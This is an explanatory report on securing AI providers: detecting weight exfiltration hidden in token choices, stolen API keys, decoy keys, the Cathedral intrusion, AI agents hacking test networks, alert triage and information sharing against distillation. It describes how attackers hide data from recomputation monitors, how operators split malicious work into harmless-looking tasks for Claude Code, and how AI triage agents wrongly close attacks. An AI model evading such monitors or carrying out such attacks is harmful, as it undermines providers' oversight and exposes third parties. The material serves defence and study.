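Honest servers also produce some mismatches, because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If "big" scores 2.31 and "large" scores 2.30, a rounding error of 0.02 can reverse their order. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens could change this way.

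The attacker can hide data only in token choices that the check would accept. A position with A acceptable tokens carries at most log₂ A bits, so one acceptable token carries no data and two carry at most one bit. The sum over all positions limits how much data can leak, whatever code the attacker uses.

For Qwen3-30B, an open model, the ceiling was below 0.5% of the information the outgoing text could otherwise carry. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that, with this limit, an attacker using a terabyte of daily traffic would need more than 200 days to take a 1-terabyte model, instead of one day. A 2-terabyte model would take more than 400 days, and its owner might have replaced it by then.

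The provider doesn't have to recheck much traffic. If a share p of answers contains hidden data, the chance that a random sample of n answers includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a sample of about 460 answers gives a 99% chance. But the provider may still fail to recognise a tampered answer in the sample, because a careful attacker leaves very little evidence in each.

### How the check performs as an alarm

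The paper gives the per-token false positive rate for the Qwen result as 10⁻² in one place and 10⁻²% in another, a hundredfold difference. If errors are independent, 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token at the lower rate, and 99% would at the higher rate. Even the lower rate is too high for a provider that wants to investigate every flag.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* tested an alarm that goes off at the first token in the most serious category. Within 250 responses, it went off on every stream of honest traffic and on none of the streams from an attacker who couldn't see the seed. This attacker used only tokens that the model rated highly, which the rule treats as merely suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine scores over time, so the result counts against this simple alarm more than against recomputation.

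The newer method adds up evidence over whole responses. It looks at how narrowly the top token beat the second, because rounding can easily reverse a near-tie but rarely changes a clear winner. Just counting responses with a mismatch wouldn't work, since 41 to 87% of honest responses have at least one. Against the attacker without the seed, the alarm went off after a median of 6 to 14 responses, depending on the model.

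An attacker who knows the seed can tamper only with near-ties. The next table shows how often the method caught this attacker within 250 responses.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |

The last two models produce more honest mismatches where the winner was clear, which makes an attack easier to hide. A provider would have to measure these mismatches on its own models and machines, and again after each major software change.

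The missed attacks leak data very slowly. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes would take about 530 trillion tokens, or a year and a half on a service that generates a trillion tokens a day. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker might copy an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system and then need only the key. Backups therefore need their own limits and alarms.

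The method also assumes that the attacker hasn't reached the checking server, altered the logs, learned which answers will be sampled or gained control of the randomness. These conditions are hard to meet once someone has broken into the main servers. They are more plausible if a different team runs the checking server on separate equipment.

Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers. In October 2026, the company reported a prototype of its own version, which runs on live traffic and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also signs all its internal token traffic so that other systems can detect changes. The signatures have caught one rare, harmless glitch, which is a good sign that they work, but Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate for deliberate attacks.

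### How thieves use and resell access keys

Programmers sometimes leave access keys in code that they publish, where anyone can search for them.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how a network it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources. According to Information Security Buzz, the network had three tiers. Creators built the tools, providers distributed them, and users generated the forbidden content, including intimate images of people who hadn't consented. The group altered what the AI services could do and resold access to them.

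Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that someone was using stolen Azure OpenAI keys (Paganini, 2025). It sued ten unidentified people that December and named four of them in February 2025. These dates don't show how long the thieves had been using the keys before Microsoft noticed.

Stolen keys can be easier to detect when access to them is resold through a shared tool. In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that one defendant controlled both stolen keys and the source code for a tool called de3u. If requests made with the keys of 200 unrelated customers all start arriving in the same unusual format on the same day, the keys have probably been stolen, because that many customers are unlikely to adopt a new program at once.

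### Signs that someone has stolen a key

The theft of a single key usually shows up as a sudden change in how that key is used. Suppose a shop's customer-service program runs on one server in Ireland, calls one small model and costs $40 a day. One night, a thief starts using its key to send requests from three other countries to the provider's most expensive model, at $2,000 an hour. The provider can see the new countries and the new model from the first requests. An alarm set at $80 of daily spending would go off within two and a half minutes if the provider counted costs continuously. If it updated them every eight hours, the thief could spend $16,000 before the alarm went off.

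None of these signs is reliable alone, because honest customers travel, try new models and have busy days. Suppose a provider has a million active keys. On a given day, 1% are used from a new country, 0.5% call a new model and 0.2% triple their spending. Alerting on the first sign alone would produce 10,000 false alerts a day. If the three signs were independent, alerting only when all three appeared together would produce one false alert every ten days. But they often coincide, for example when a company launches its product abroad on a newer model. An automatic message asking the customer whether it expected the change would settle many such cases quickly.

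Resellers can avoid the spending alarm by using many keys lightly. Spending $20 a day on each of 500 stolen keys gives them $10,000 of access a day, but raises the shop's daily bill only from $40 to $60. Customers can limit the damage in advance by capping each key's spending and restricting it to certain models and addresses. If a key works only from the shop's server, it is almost useless to a thief elsewhere.

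These signs also work poorly when the thief is an insider. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an Anthropic key and used models outside their assigned work. This access stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological-weapons requests.

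Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data. Anthropic's own monitoring had apparently failed to raise an effective alert for weeks before the tip. If "several weeks" means three, halving the response time would have shortened the exposure by about 0.15%.

### Decoy keys

A *decoy key* looks real, but no legitimate program uses it. The defender leaves it where a thief would look, such as a private code repository or a settings file, and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. This avoids the base-rate problem of most detectors, because legitimate users and programs almost never use the key. The rare false alarms can come from a curious employee or a security scanner that tests every key it finds.

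The alert can also show where the thief has been if each system has its own decoy. For example, a request that uses the payroll server's decoy means that someone has read files on that server. A decoy in public code is less informative because automated scanners will probably find it and try it.

A decoy key triggers an alert only if the thief tries it. Suppose a file holds nine real keys and one decoy that all look alike, and a thief tries three at random. The chance of an alert is 30%. With three decoys among the nine real keys, it rises to 62%. A thief who already knows which key the company uses will avoid the decoys, so they can supplement checks on real keys but can't replace them. Anthropic's 2025 security report lists honeypots, decoy systems that work on the same principle, among its monitoring measures.

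### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 a security start-up, Cathedral, revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents found a way in after less than 12 hours, through a flaw in another company's business software. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account based on The Washington Post's reporting, adds that the agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models.

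The whole attempt took longer than 12 hours. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's software and failed. Those attempts might have served as a warning, but Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for flaws. Such programmes attract many attempts, and analysts can't treat each one as an emergency.

Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The monitoring apparently missed the rest, or at least Anthropic hasn't claimed otherwise. Neither company has published how much time passed between the first entry and the first flag.

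The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral argued that ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust its systems. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though he said this was a common difficulty.

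The agents didn't reach any model weights, the code of Anthropic's AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models. But limits on outgoing data would have done little to protect what they did reach, because a 10-megabyte file of salaries can be sent in ten seconds under a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

### How fast AI attackers work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network in every completed run, without human help. AISI hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

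GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). In response, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

At that speed, the processing delays described earlier determine whether a company can respond in time. The nightly batch job in that example would have produced its first score about 20 hours after the fastest attacker had finished, while the five-minute stream would have left more than five hours to respond. Even that is too short for a company with no analysts working between six in the evening and nine the next morning.

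The test probably overstates how fast the models would be against a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them a head start, and no security team was watching. AISI had noted earlier in the year that its simulated networks also lacked penalties for setting off alerts. The models therefore had no reason to avoid detection, and an attack that tries to may well take longer. But at $50 per attempt, an attacker could run a hundred attempts for $5,000 and would need only one to go unnoticed.

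Limits on the rate of outgoing data become more valuable as break-ins get faster. If the limit is 1 megabyte a second, an attacker who takes over a network in five hours still needs 23 days to copy out 2 terabytes, unless the break-in also gives them control of the limit. The provider should enforce the limit on separate equipment with separate logins, and send an alert whenever someone tries to raise it.

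## From alert to action inside the company

If someone raises the limit on outgoing data at three in the morning, the resulting alert helps only once a person with the authority to lower the limit sees it, believes it and acts. In many companies this is the job of a *security operations centre* (SOC), a team that watches alerts, often around the clock. Anthropic has one team for intrusions into its own systems and another for customers who misuse its models.

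The standard public guidance in the United States is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST, the government's standards agency. It sets out what an organisation should do at each stage of responding to an incident, but leaves the detailed procedures to each organisation because they change too often and vary too much for one document.

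### What happens to an alert

A typical alert goes through six steps.

1. The system opens a ticket, a record that stays with the case until someone closes it.
2. A program adds context, such as the account's age, payment history and earlier alerts.
3. The system merges the ticket with others that seem to concern the same attack.
4. An analyst checks whether the alert is real and gives it a severity level.
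5. The ticket goes to a named person, with a deadline for a reply.
6. If nobody replies in time, the system contacts someone else.

Context often shows whether an alert is a real threat. A sudden jump to 40 times an account's usual traffic is less alarming if the ticket shows that the customer told the sales team about a product launch last week. Anthropic (2026) describes an internal tool called CLUE, built on Claude, that searches Slack messages, internal documents and code for such explanations. It might find that a team had planned the maintenance that set off an alarm.

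Merging alerts saves even more work. If 1,000 linked accounts each set off three detectors, analysts face 3,000 alerts about one campaign. Merging can also reveal attacks that no single alert would. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and let suspicion spread between linked people, devices and services. Among attacks that left traces in several parts of the network, this raised the share found from 62% to 81%, with the same signals and a limit of ten false positives a day.

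Nelson and colleagues advise ranking incidents rather than handling them in order of arrival. They suggest considering factors such as how important the affected system is, what data is at risk, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the company could recover. Stolen model weights can't be recovered, so a small unexplained transfer from the server that holds the weights should come before a large but ordinary case of account fraud.

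### Reaching someone who can act

The following severity levels and deadlines are invented, but many on-call systems work this way.

| Severity | Example | Reply due | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Unexplained transfer from the weight store | 5 minutes | Call the backup, then the head of security |
| High | 1,000 linked accounts extracting reasoning | 15 minutes | Call the backup, then the team's manager |
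| Medium | One account just over the threshold | 4 hours | Pass to the next shift |
| Low | One odd request | 1 week | Include in the weekly review |

If each person misses a call 10% of the time, the chance that three people in a row miss it is 0.1%. That assumes the misses are independent, which they won't be if, for example, all three are on the same flight. At the 640,000 answers a day that Anthropic counted in the Alibaba campaign, an attacker would collect about 6,700 answers during a 15-minute wait, and 400,000 if the alert were left from six in the evening until nine the next morning.

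Calling the backup only helps if that person has the authority to act. Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalation, which usually means adding people or time, from elevation, which means involving more senior managers. A company should decide in advance who may shut a system down, because an analyst who has to find that out during an attack loses time. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst at an outside monitoring firm said, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications", so the firm could only notify its customers and wait for them to act.

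Escalation can also fail because the person who receives the alert ignores it. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target, in which attackers stole customers' card data. Target's new $1.6 million detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off.

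### Why queues grow suddenly

Suppose a team can clear 60 alerts an hour. In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random moments, handling times vary randomly, and the team works through a single queue in order. If λ alerts arrive each hour and the team can clear μ, the mean time from arrival to resolution is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

| Alerts arriving per hour | Mean time to resolution |
|---|---|
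| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 12 minutes |
| 58 | 30 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |
| 60 | Grows without limit |

For a team that can resolve 60 alerts an hour, going from 50 to 58 adds 16% to the work but makes the mean time to resolution five times as long. Random arrivals come in bunches, and the team can't save up its idle minutes. At 50 alerts an hour, it has room for ten more, which is enough to clear a bunch fairly quickly. At 58 it has room for only two more, so the next bunch often arrives before the team has cleared the last one.

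The formula treats the team as a single analyst who takes a minute per alert. Ten analysts who each take ten minutes per alert have the same capacity, but their mean time is about 13 minutes at 50 alerts an hour and 36 minutes at 58. The delay still rises steeply as the team nears its limit.

A surge can delay alerts long after it ends. If a faulty detector brings arrivals to 90 an hour for eight hours, the backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 240. An alert arriving then waits four hours. When arrivals return to 50 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only ten an hour and takes another 24 hours to clear.

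Severity levels spare urgent alerts most of this delay. At 58 alerts an hour, if a tenth are urgent and go to the front of the queue, their mean time to resolution falls from 30 minutes to about two, while the mean for the rest rises from 30 minutes to about 33. This is an excellent trade if the severity levels are right, but an attack that the system wrongly labels as routine waits a little longer than it would without severity levels.

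### How analysts cope with false alarms

The 99% false positive rate in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is a dubious statistic for SOCs in general. They surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, and the figure comes from one interviewee's description of their own team's alarms. Survey respondents' figures varied widely. One found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. Yet *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes an AI triage system, cites the paper as evidence that empirical studies report false positive rates near 99%.

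Alahmadi and colleagues also found that most of these alarms were what analysts called *benign triggers*, meaning that the detector correctly found what it was looking for but the cause was legitimate. For example, alarms are often set off by outdated Java software that a company knows about and keeps for business reasons. Other alarms come from bad rules. One analyst's customer sold a "drop table", which the analyst believed was a kind of folding side table. Each sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data.

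The distinction matters to an AI provider because the two problems need different remedies. A better detector may fix a badly written rule. A benign trigger, such as a customer who runs the same maths benchmark every week, needs a note on the account so that the next analyst doesn't have to repeat the investigation.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested whether false alarms make people worse at triage. They recruited 52 volunteers, mostly through university computing courses and mailing lists, and discarded one person's data. Each participant judged 50 alarms warning that a user had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other.

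| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were real attacks | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught. The second group took 40% longer, and two-thirds of its escalations were false, compared with one-fifth in the first group. Layman and Roden conclude that fewer false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate.

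Most of the fall in precision comes from the lower base rate, though. Judging by the medians, participants in the first group escalated about 21% of false alarms. If equally skilled people faced seven real attacks and 43 false alarms, they would escalate about six real attacks and nine false alarms, for a precision of about 39%. The actual precision was 33%, so false alarms seem to have harmed judgement only slightly, if at all. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms hurt performance. But the experiment lasted only an hour, so it couldn't measure how months of false alarms affect someone's attention.

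Experienced analysts also struggle to explain their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed six cases from a European SOC to 12 of its full-time analysts. The analysts' verdicts were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain well. The study is small, but it suggests that an AI provider shouldn't rely on the reason written on a ticket when a banned customer appeals, so the analyst should attach the evidence too.

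### AI systems that do the triage

An AI system can look at every alert, which people often can't. Anthropic reports that CLUE examines each alert first, labels it malicious, a true positive, a false positive or expected behaviour, and attaches a confidence score. Investigations that used to take hours now take three or four minutes. The share of false positives fell from about one in three to 7%, but a system that closed alerts too readily would also produce a low share. Anthropic gives no figure for real attacks that CLUE dismissed, and says accuracy is harder to measure than speed.

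The best evidence on how people work with such a system comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 professional analysts sorted suspicious emails that employees had reported. One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious listed first. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had chosen it.

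Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts who didn't, if the AI closed the emails it judged harmless. This assumes the AI makes no mistakes, as it made none on the 93 emails in the trial. The gain was 3.1 times under less favourable assumptions, in which the AI caught 80% of malicious emails, 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious, and more of the emails overall were malicious. Bono attributes about 83% of the gain in both cases to the shorter queue and the rest to the verdicts and explanations.

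Bono also planted errors, giving some malicious emails a "harmless" verdict. Analysts who saw that verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working without AI missed 17%. Bono, whose employer sells the product, concludes that people add little by rechecking emails the AI has called harmless. It may be better for them to recheck a sample without seeing the verdict. If an AI closes 1,000 alerts a day and one in 200 is a real attack, analysts who recheck 50 a day and miss 17% of attacks would find a real attack about every five days. They could use these finds to estimate how many attacks the AI dismisses.

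How often an AI dismisses attacks depends heavily on the test. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98% of one set of alerts correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96%. But the set was small, and each alert came with the relevant evidence, which an analyst usually has to find.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that had to search for their own evidence. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and used 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common designs they used. They often searched in the wrong place, found nothing, and took this as a sign that nothing had happened. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One such method corrected 16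 wrong decisions but turned 79 correct ones into errors.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third judges between them. The judge needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Since 18.0% of all alerts came from the attack, only about a dozen of the escalated alerts were false alarms.

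That is a striking improvement, but we can't tell from this test how much of it would carry over to other attacks. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules, without investigating any, would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, slightly fewer than the new system missed. Tsegai and colleagues also designed the system after studying how the other agents failed on the same alerts.

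Canale found a similar problem in a different simulation. A language model removed 90% of the false positives it saw but also closed 31 to 44% of the attacks. It did much better when a fixed policy decided in advance which alerts it could close. The policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and those alerts accounted for 80% of the detected attacks. The model, Google's Gemini 4, closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. With so few cases, the true share of attacks it would close could still be as high as 11%. In three new simulations, it closed four attacks.

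The complete system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, but only 17% of attacks of the types Canale excluded when tuning it. Triage cannot recover attacks that never produced an alert.

None of these tests included distillation, where an AI would have to rely largely on payment records, timing and links between accounts. It might be better or worse at this than at reading emails. Until someone tests this, a provider would do well to let the AI gather context and prioritize the alert queue, but close only low-risk alerts.

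### Choosing a response

An analyst who believes an alert still has to choose what to do about the account.

| Response | Effect on a distiller | Cost if the customer is honest | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the account down | Fewer answers a day | Delays | Yes |
| Demand proof of identity | Makes new accounts more expensive | Paperwork and less privacy | Yes, with time to comply |
| Shorten answers openly | Less useful training data | Less useful answers | Yes |
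| Alter answers secretly | Unreliable training data | Wrong answers without warning | No |
| Suspend the account | No answers for now | An outage | Briefly, on strong evidence |
| Ban a whole cluster | All its accounts close at once | Many customers lose service | No |

Secretly altering answers is the most dangerous of these mistakes. A hospital may act on subtly wrong answers without realizing it, whereas it will notice a slowed account and complain. The deception may also not work for long, since distillers' software checks the quality of answers for signs of tampering.

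Milder responses are useful because a provider is rarely certain. Suppose an attacker's account costs the provider $1,000 a day in lost answers. Slowing it down cuts that to $100 but costs an honest customer $20 a day, while suspending it cuts the loss to zero but costs an honest customer $2,000. If p is the probability that the account is hostile, the expected costs per day are

do nothing: 1,000p

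slow down: 100p + 20(1 − p)

suspend: 2,000(1 − p)

With these invented costs, doing nothing is cheapest when p is below about 2%, and suspending the account is cheapest when p is above about 95%. Between those values, the provider should slow the account down while someone investigates. A provider that could only suspend or do nothing would have to suspend once p reached 67%, and a third of the accounts at that threshold would be honest.

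Many SOCs are reluctant to automate even these steps. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most avoid any automatic decision that could disrupt the business, because false positives have made them distrust their tools. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, such as isolating an infected machine, as long as staff can also choose actions manually. They also suggest considering how long each measure should last, from an emergency fix to be removed within hours to a permanent one.

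An automatic suspension could likewise expire after an hour unless an analyst confirms it. This limits the harm to honest customers, but if the queue is long, suspensions may expire before an analyst reviews them, and attackers would regain access. In the queueing model above, almost no suspensions would expire before review at 50 alerts an hour, but about 14% would at 58. Alerts that come with a suspension should therefore go near the front of the queue.

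A provider also needs a cap on the number of accounts its system can suspend in an hour. Without a cap, the system might suspend every user of a new coding tool that sets off a detector by accident. But a real attack can also involve more accounts than the cap allows, so the system should immediately call the person on duty when it reaches the cap.

### Acting at once or watching

If a provider closes an account as soon as it confirms that the account belongs to a campaign, it stops the loss from that account but also warns the campaign's operator. The operator may then change payment cards, IP addresses and prompts on all the other accounts. Operators such as MiniMax have adapted to changes within a day.

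Suppose a campaign collects 100,000 answers a day through 1,000 accounts, and the provider has found 200 of them. Closing those 200 prevents the campaign from collecting 20,000 answers if the operator needs a day to replace them. But if the closures make the rest of the campaign harder to trace, it collects another 100,000 answers for each extra day of searching. Closing the 200 accounts immediately is therefore worse than waiting if it delays the final shutdown by more than about five hours.

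Nelson and colleagues warn that a company that doesn't look beyond the systems it knows about may let an attack continue elsewhere indefinitely. But they also warn that deliberately leaving an attacker active to gather evidence can be dangerous, because the attacker may gain more access in the meantime. They advise consulting the legal department before doing so. Watching an attacker also tends to last longer than planned, since an investigator can always hope to find one more account. This may explain some of the 27 days before OpenAI shut down the July campaign.

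The best public example of an AI company facing this choice is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

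The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, at times making several requests a second, while people approved the main steps. Anthropic's detection system eventually reacted to the sustained activity. Anthropic gives no date for the first attack, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

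Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. During that time, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to help analyse the large amount of data involved. Banning accounts before the investigation ended gave the operators some warning, but it stopped each known account from doing further harm.

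In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the result. At that speed, an account that Anthropic found only on the last of the ten days could have had time for at least 40 such extractions, if it had access to enough databases. Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts it banned each day, or whether any break-ins succeeded after the first ban, so it's impossible to tell whether banning everyone at once on, say, day three would have been better.

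Banning accounts immediately was easier to justify in this case than it would be in a distillation campaign. Each extra day put other organisations' data at risk, and they hadn't agreed to take that risk. In a distillation campaign, most of the loss falls on the provider, which can reasonably accept a few more days of it to find the remaining accounts. Meanwhile, it can reduce the loss by slowing the known accounts a little and withholding their reasoning summaries. The operator may notice, but slow answers are less likely than a ban to reveal that the accounts have been detected, because they have many innocent explanations.

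## Warning other companies and the authorities

When a provider bans a campaign's accounts, the operator can take the same requests to another provider. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that operators use open-source "relay" tools to switch providers without rewriting their prompts. The tools advertise conversion between the request formats of OpenAI, Claude and Gemini, and the committee found that programmers had copied and modified two of them about 11,000 times.

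Each provider sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own machines. Suppose an operator pays for 12 accounts with one card, three at one provider, four at a second and five at a third. If each provider investigates only when six accounts share a card, none will investigate, though their combined records would show all 12. A provider that sees the traffic stop after a ban may also conclude that the campaign is over when the operator has only moved to another provider.

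### What companies can tell each other

In security, an *indicator* is evidence that others can search for. Useful indicators of model extraction differ in how easily an attacker can change them and in which honest customers they wrongly match.

| Indicator | How the operator escapes it | Honest customers it can match |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Rents new addresses, often within hours | Others on the same VPN or campus |
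| Payment card | Gets new cards | Clients of an agency that pays for them |
| Prompt template | Rewords it | Users of a popular tool |
| Request format of a relay tool | Modifies the software | Hobbyists who use the same tool |

Companies would rather not send each other card numbers. They can instead send a *hash*, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. But a plain hash gives little protection, because an ordinary computer can hash every possible card number from an issuer in seconds and find the match. The first eight digits of a 16-digit card usually identify the issuer and the last is a check digit, which leaves 10 million possibilities per issuer. *Private set intersection*, a cryptographic method, avoids this problem by letting two companies learn which entries their lists have in common without seeing the rest.

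Prompts are harder to share safely. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, many prompts came from Moonshot's customers, who thought they were talking to Kimi. If Anthropic had given those prompts to Google as evidence, it would have exposed the customers' questions to a second company they had never dealt with. A description of the technique is safer to share, but a program can't match it as easily.

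### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between American AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Threats include attempts to access a model without authorisation, so a network of fraudulent accounts seems to qualify. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve a detector.

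According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and used them to improve their defences. The update doesn't mention distillation, and the Forum hasn't published how many warnings members send or how quickly they arrive. An outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), also found the details of how the agreement is used unclear.

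Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief published in February 2026, describes several methods of attack. Besides asking directly for a model's reasoning, attackers can submit a draft chain of reasoning and ask the model to criticise it, which reveals how the model would have approached the problem. Another method sends the same prompts to the teacher and student models, trains a third model to tell their answers apart, and then trains the student until the third model can't. The Forum warns that each of the methods it describes also has harmless uses. For example, a physics student who asks a chatbot to check their working does much the same as an attacker who asks for criticism of a draft. Analysts can use the brief to learn what to look for, but a company that blocked everything it describes would block a lot of honest customers.

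Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation attempts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, drawing on reporting from the same month, says the exchange was still limited because the companies weren't sure what competition law let them share.

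### Competition law

Competition authorities worry when rivals exchange information. If OpenAI and Anthropic shared pricing plans, they could more easily avoid undercutting each other, and an agreement to refuse the same customer could look like a boycott. US courts would probably judge an exchange of security information under the *rule of reason*, which weighs its benefits against the harm to competition. According to Just Security, narrow sharing about distillation should pass that test. But lawyers would have to analyse each case, and that may take so long that an IP address is no longer useful.

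In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declared that US competition law, which they enforce, should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects companies from some lawsuits over such sharing. That protection may not cover warnings about distillation, because the act's definition of a cybersecurity threat leaves out actions that solely violate consumer terms of service. An operator who opens false accounts and then asks ordinary questions does little more than that. The act would more likely protect a warning about OpenAI's July case, in which the attackers exploited a technical flaw.

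The protection may also end soon. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps it in place only until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on speech.

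The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the two agencies also withdrew a set of healthcare policies that had created safe harbours for some information sharing, and later their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies then asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. In June the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that companies still need to know what competition and export control laws allow them to share, and whether the public could obtain what they voluntarily give to agencies.

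### Privacy and wrong indicators

In the same inquiry, the privacy group EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) asks the agencies to consider privacy protections when they advise companies on working together. The 2015 act already requires companies to remove personal information that they know has no direct bearing on a threat before they share it. Extraction indicators make this awkward, because an IP address or a payment card is both personal information and the evidence.

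Sharing can also spread one company's mistake to others. Suppose each of five providers has a 1% chance of wrongly banning a particular honest customer. If they decide independently, the chance that all five ban that customer is one in 10 billion. If all five act on one shared indicator, the chance is 1%, and the customer has no other provider to use. A programmer whose work depends on these models could lose their income because someone on the same VPN was distilling a model.

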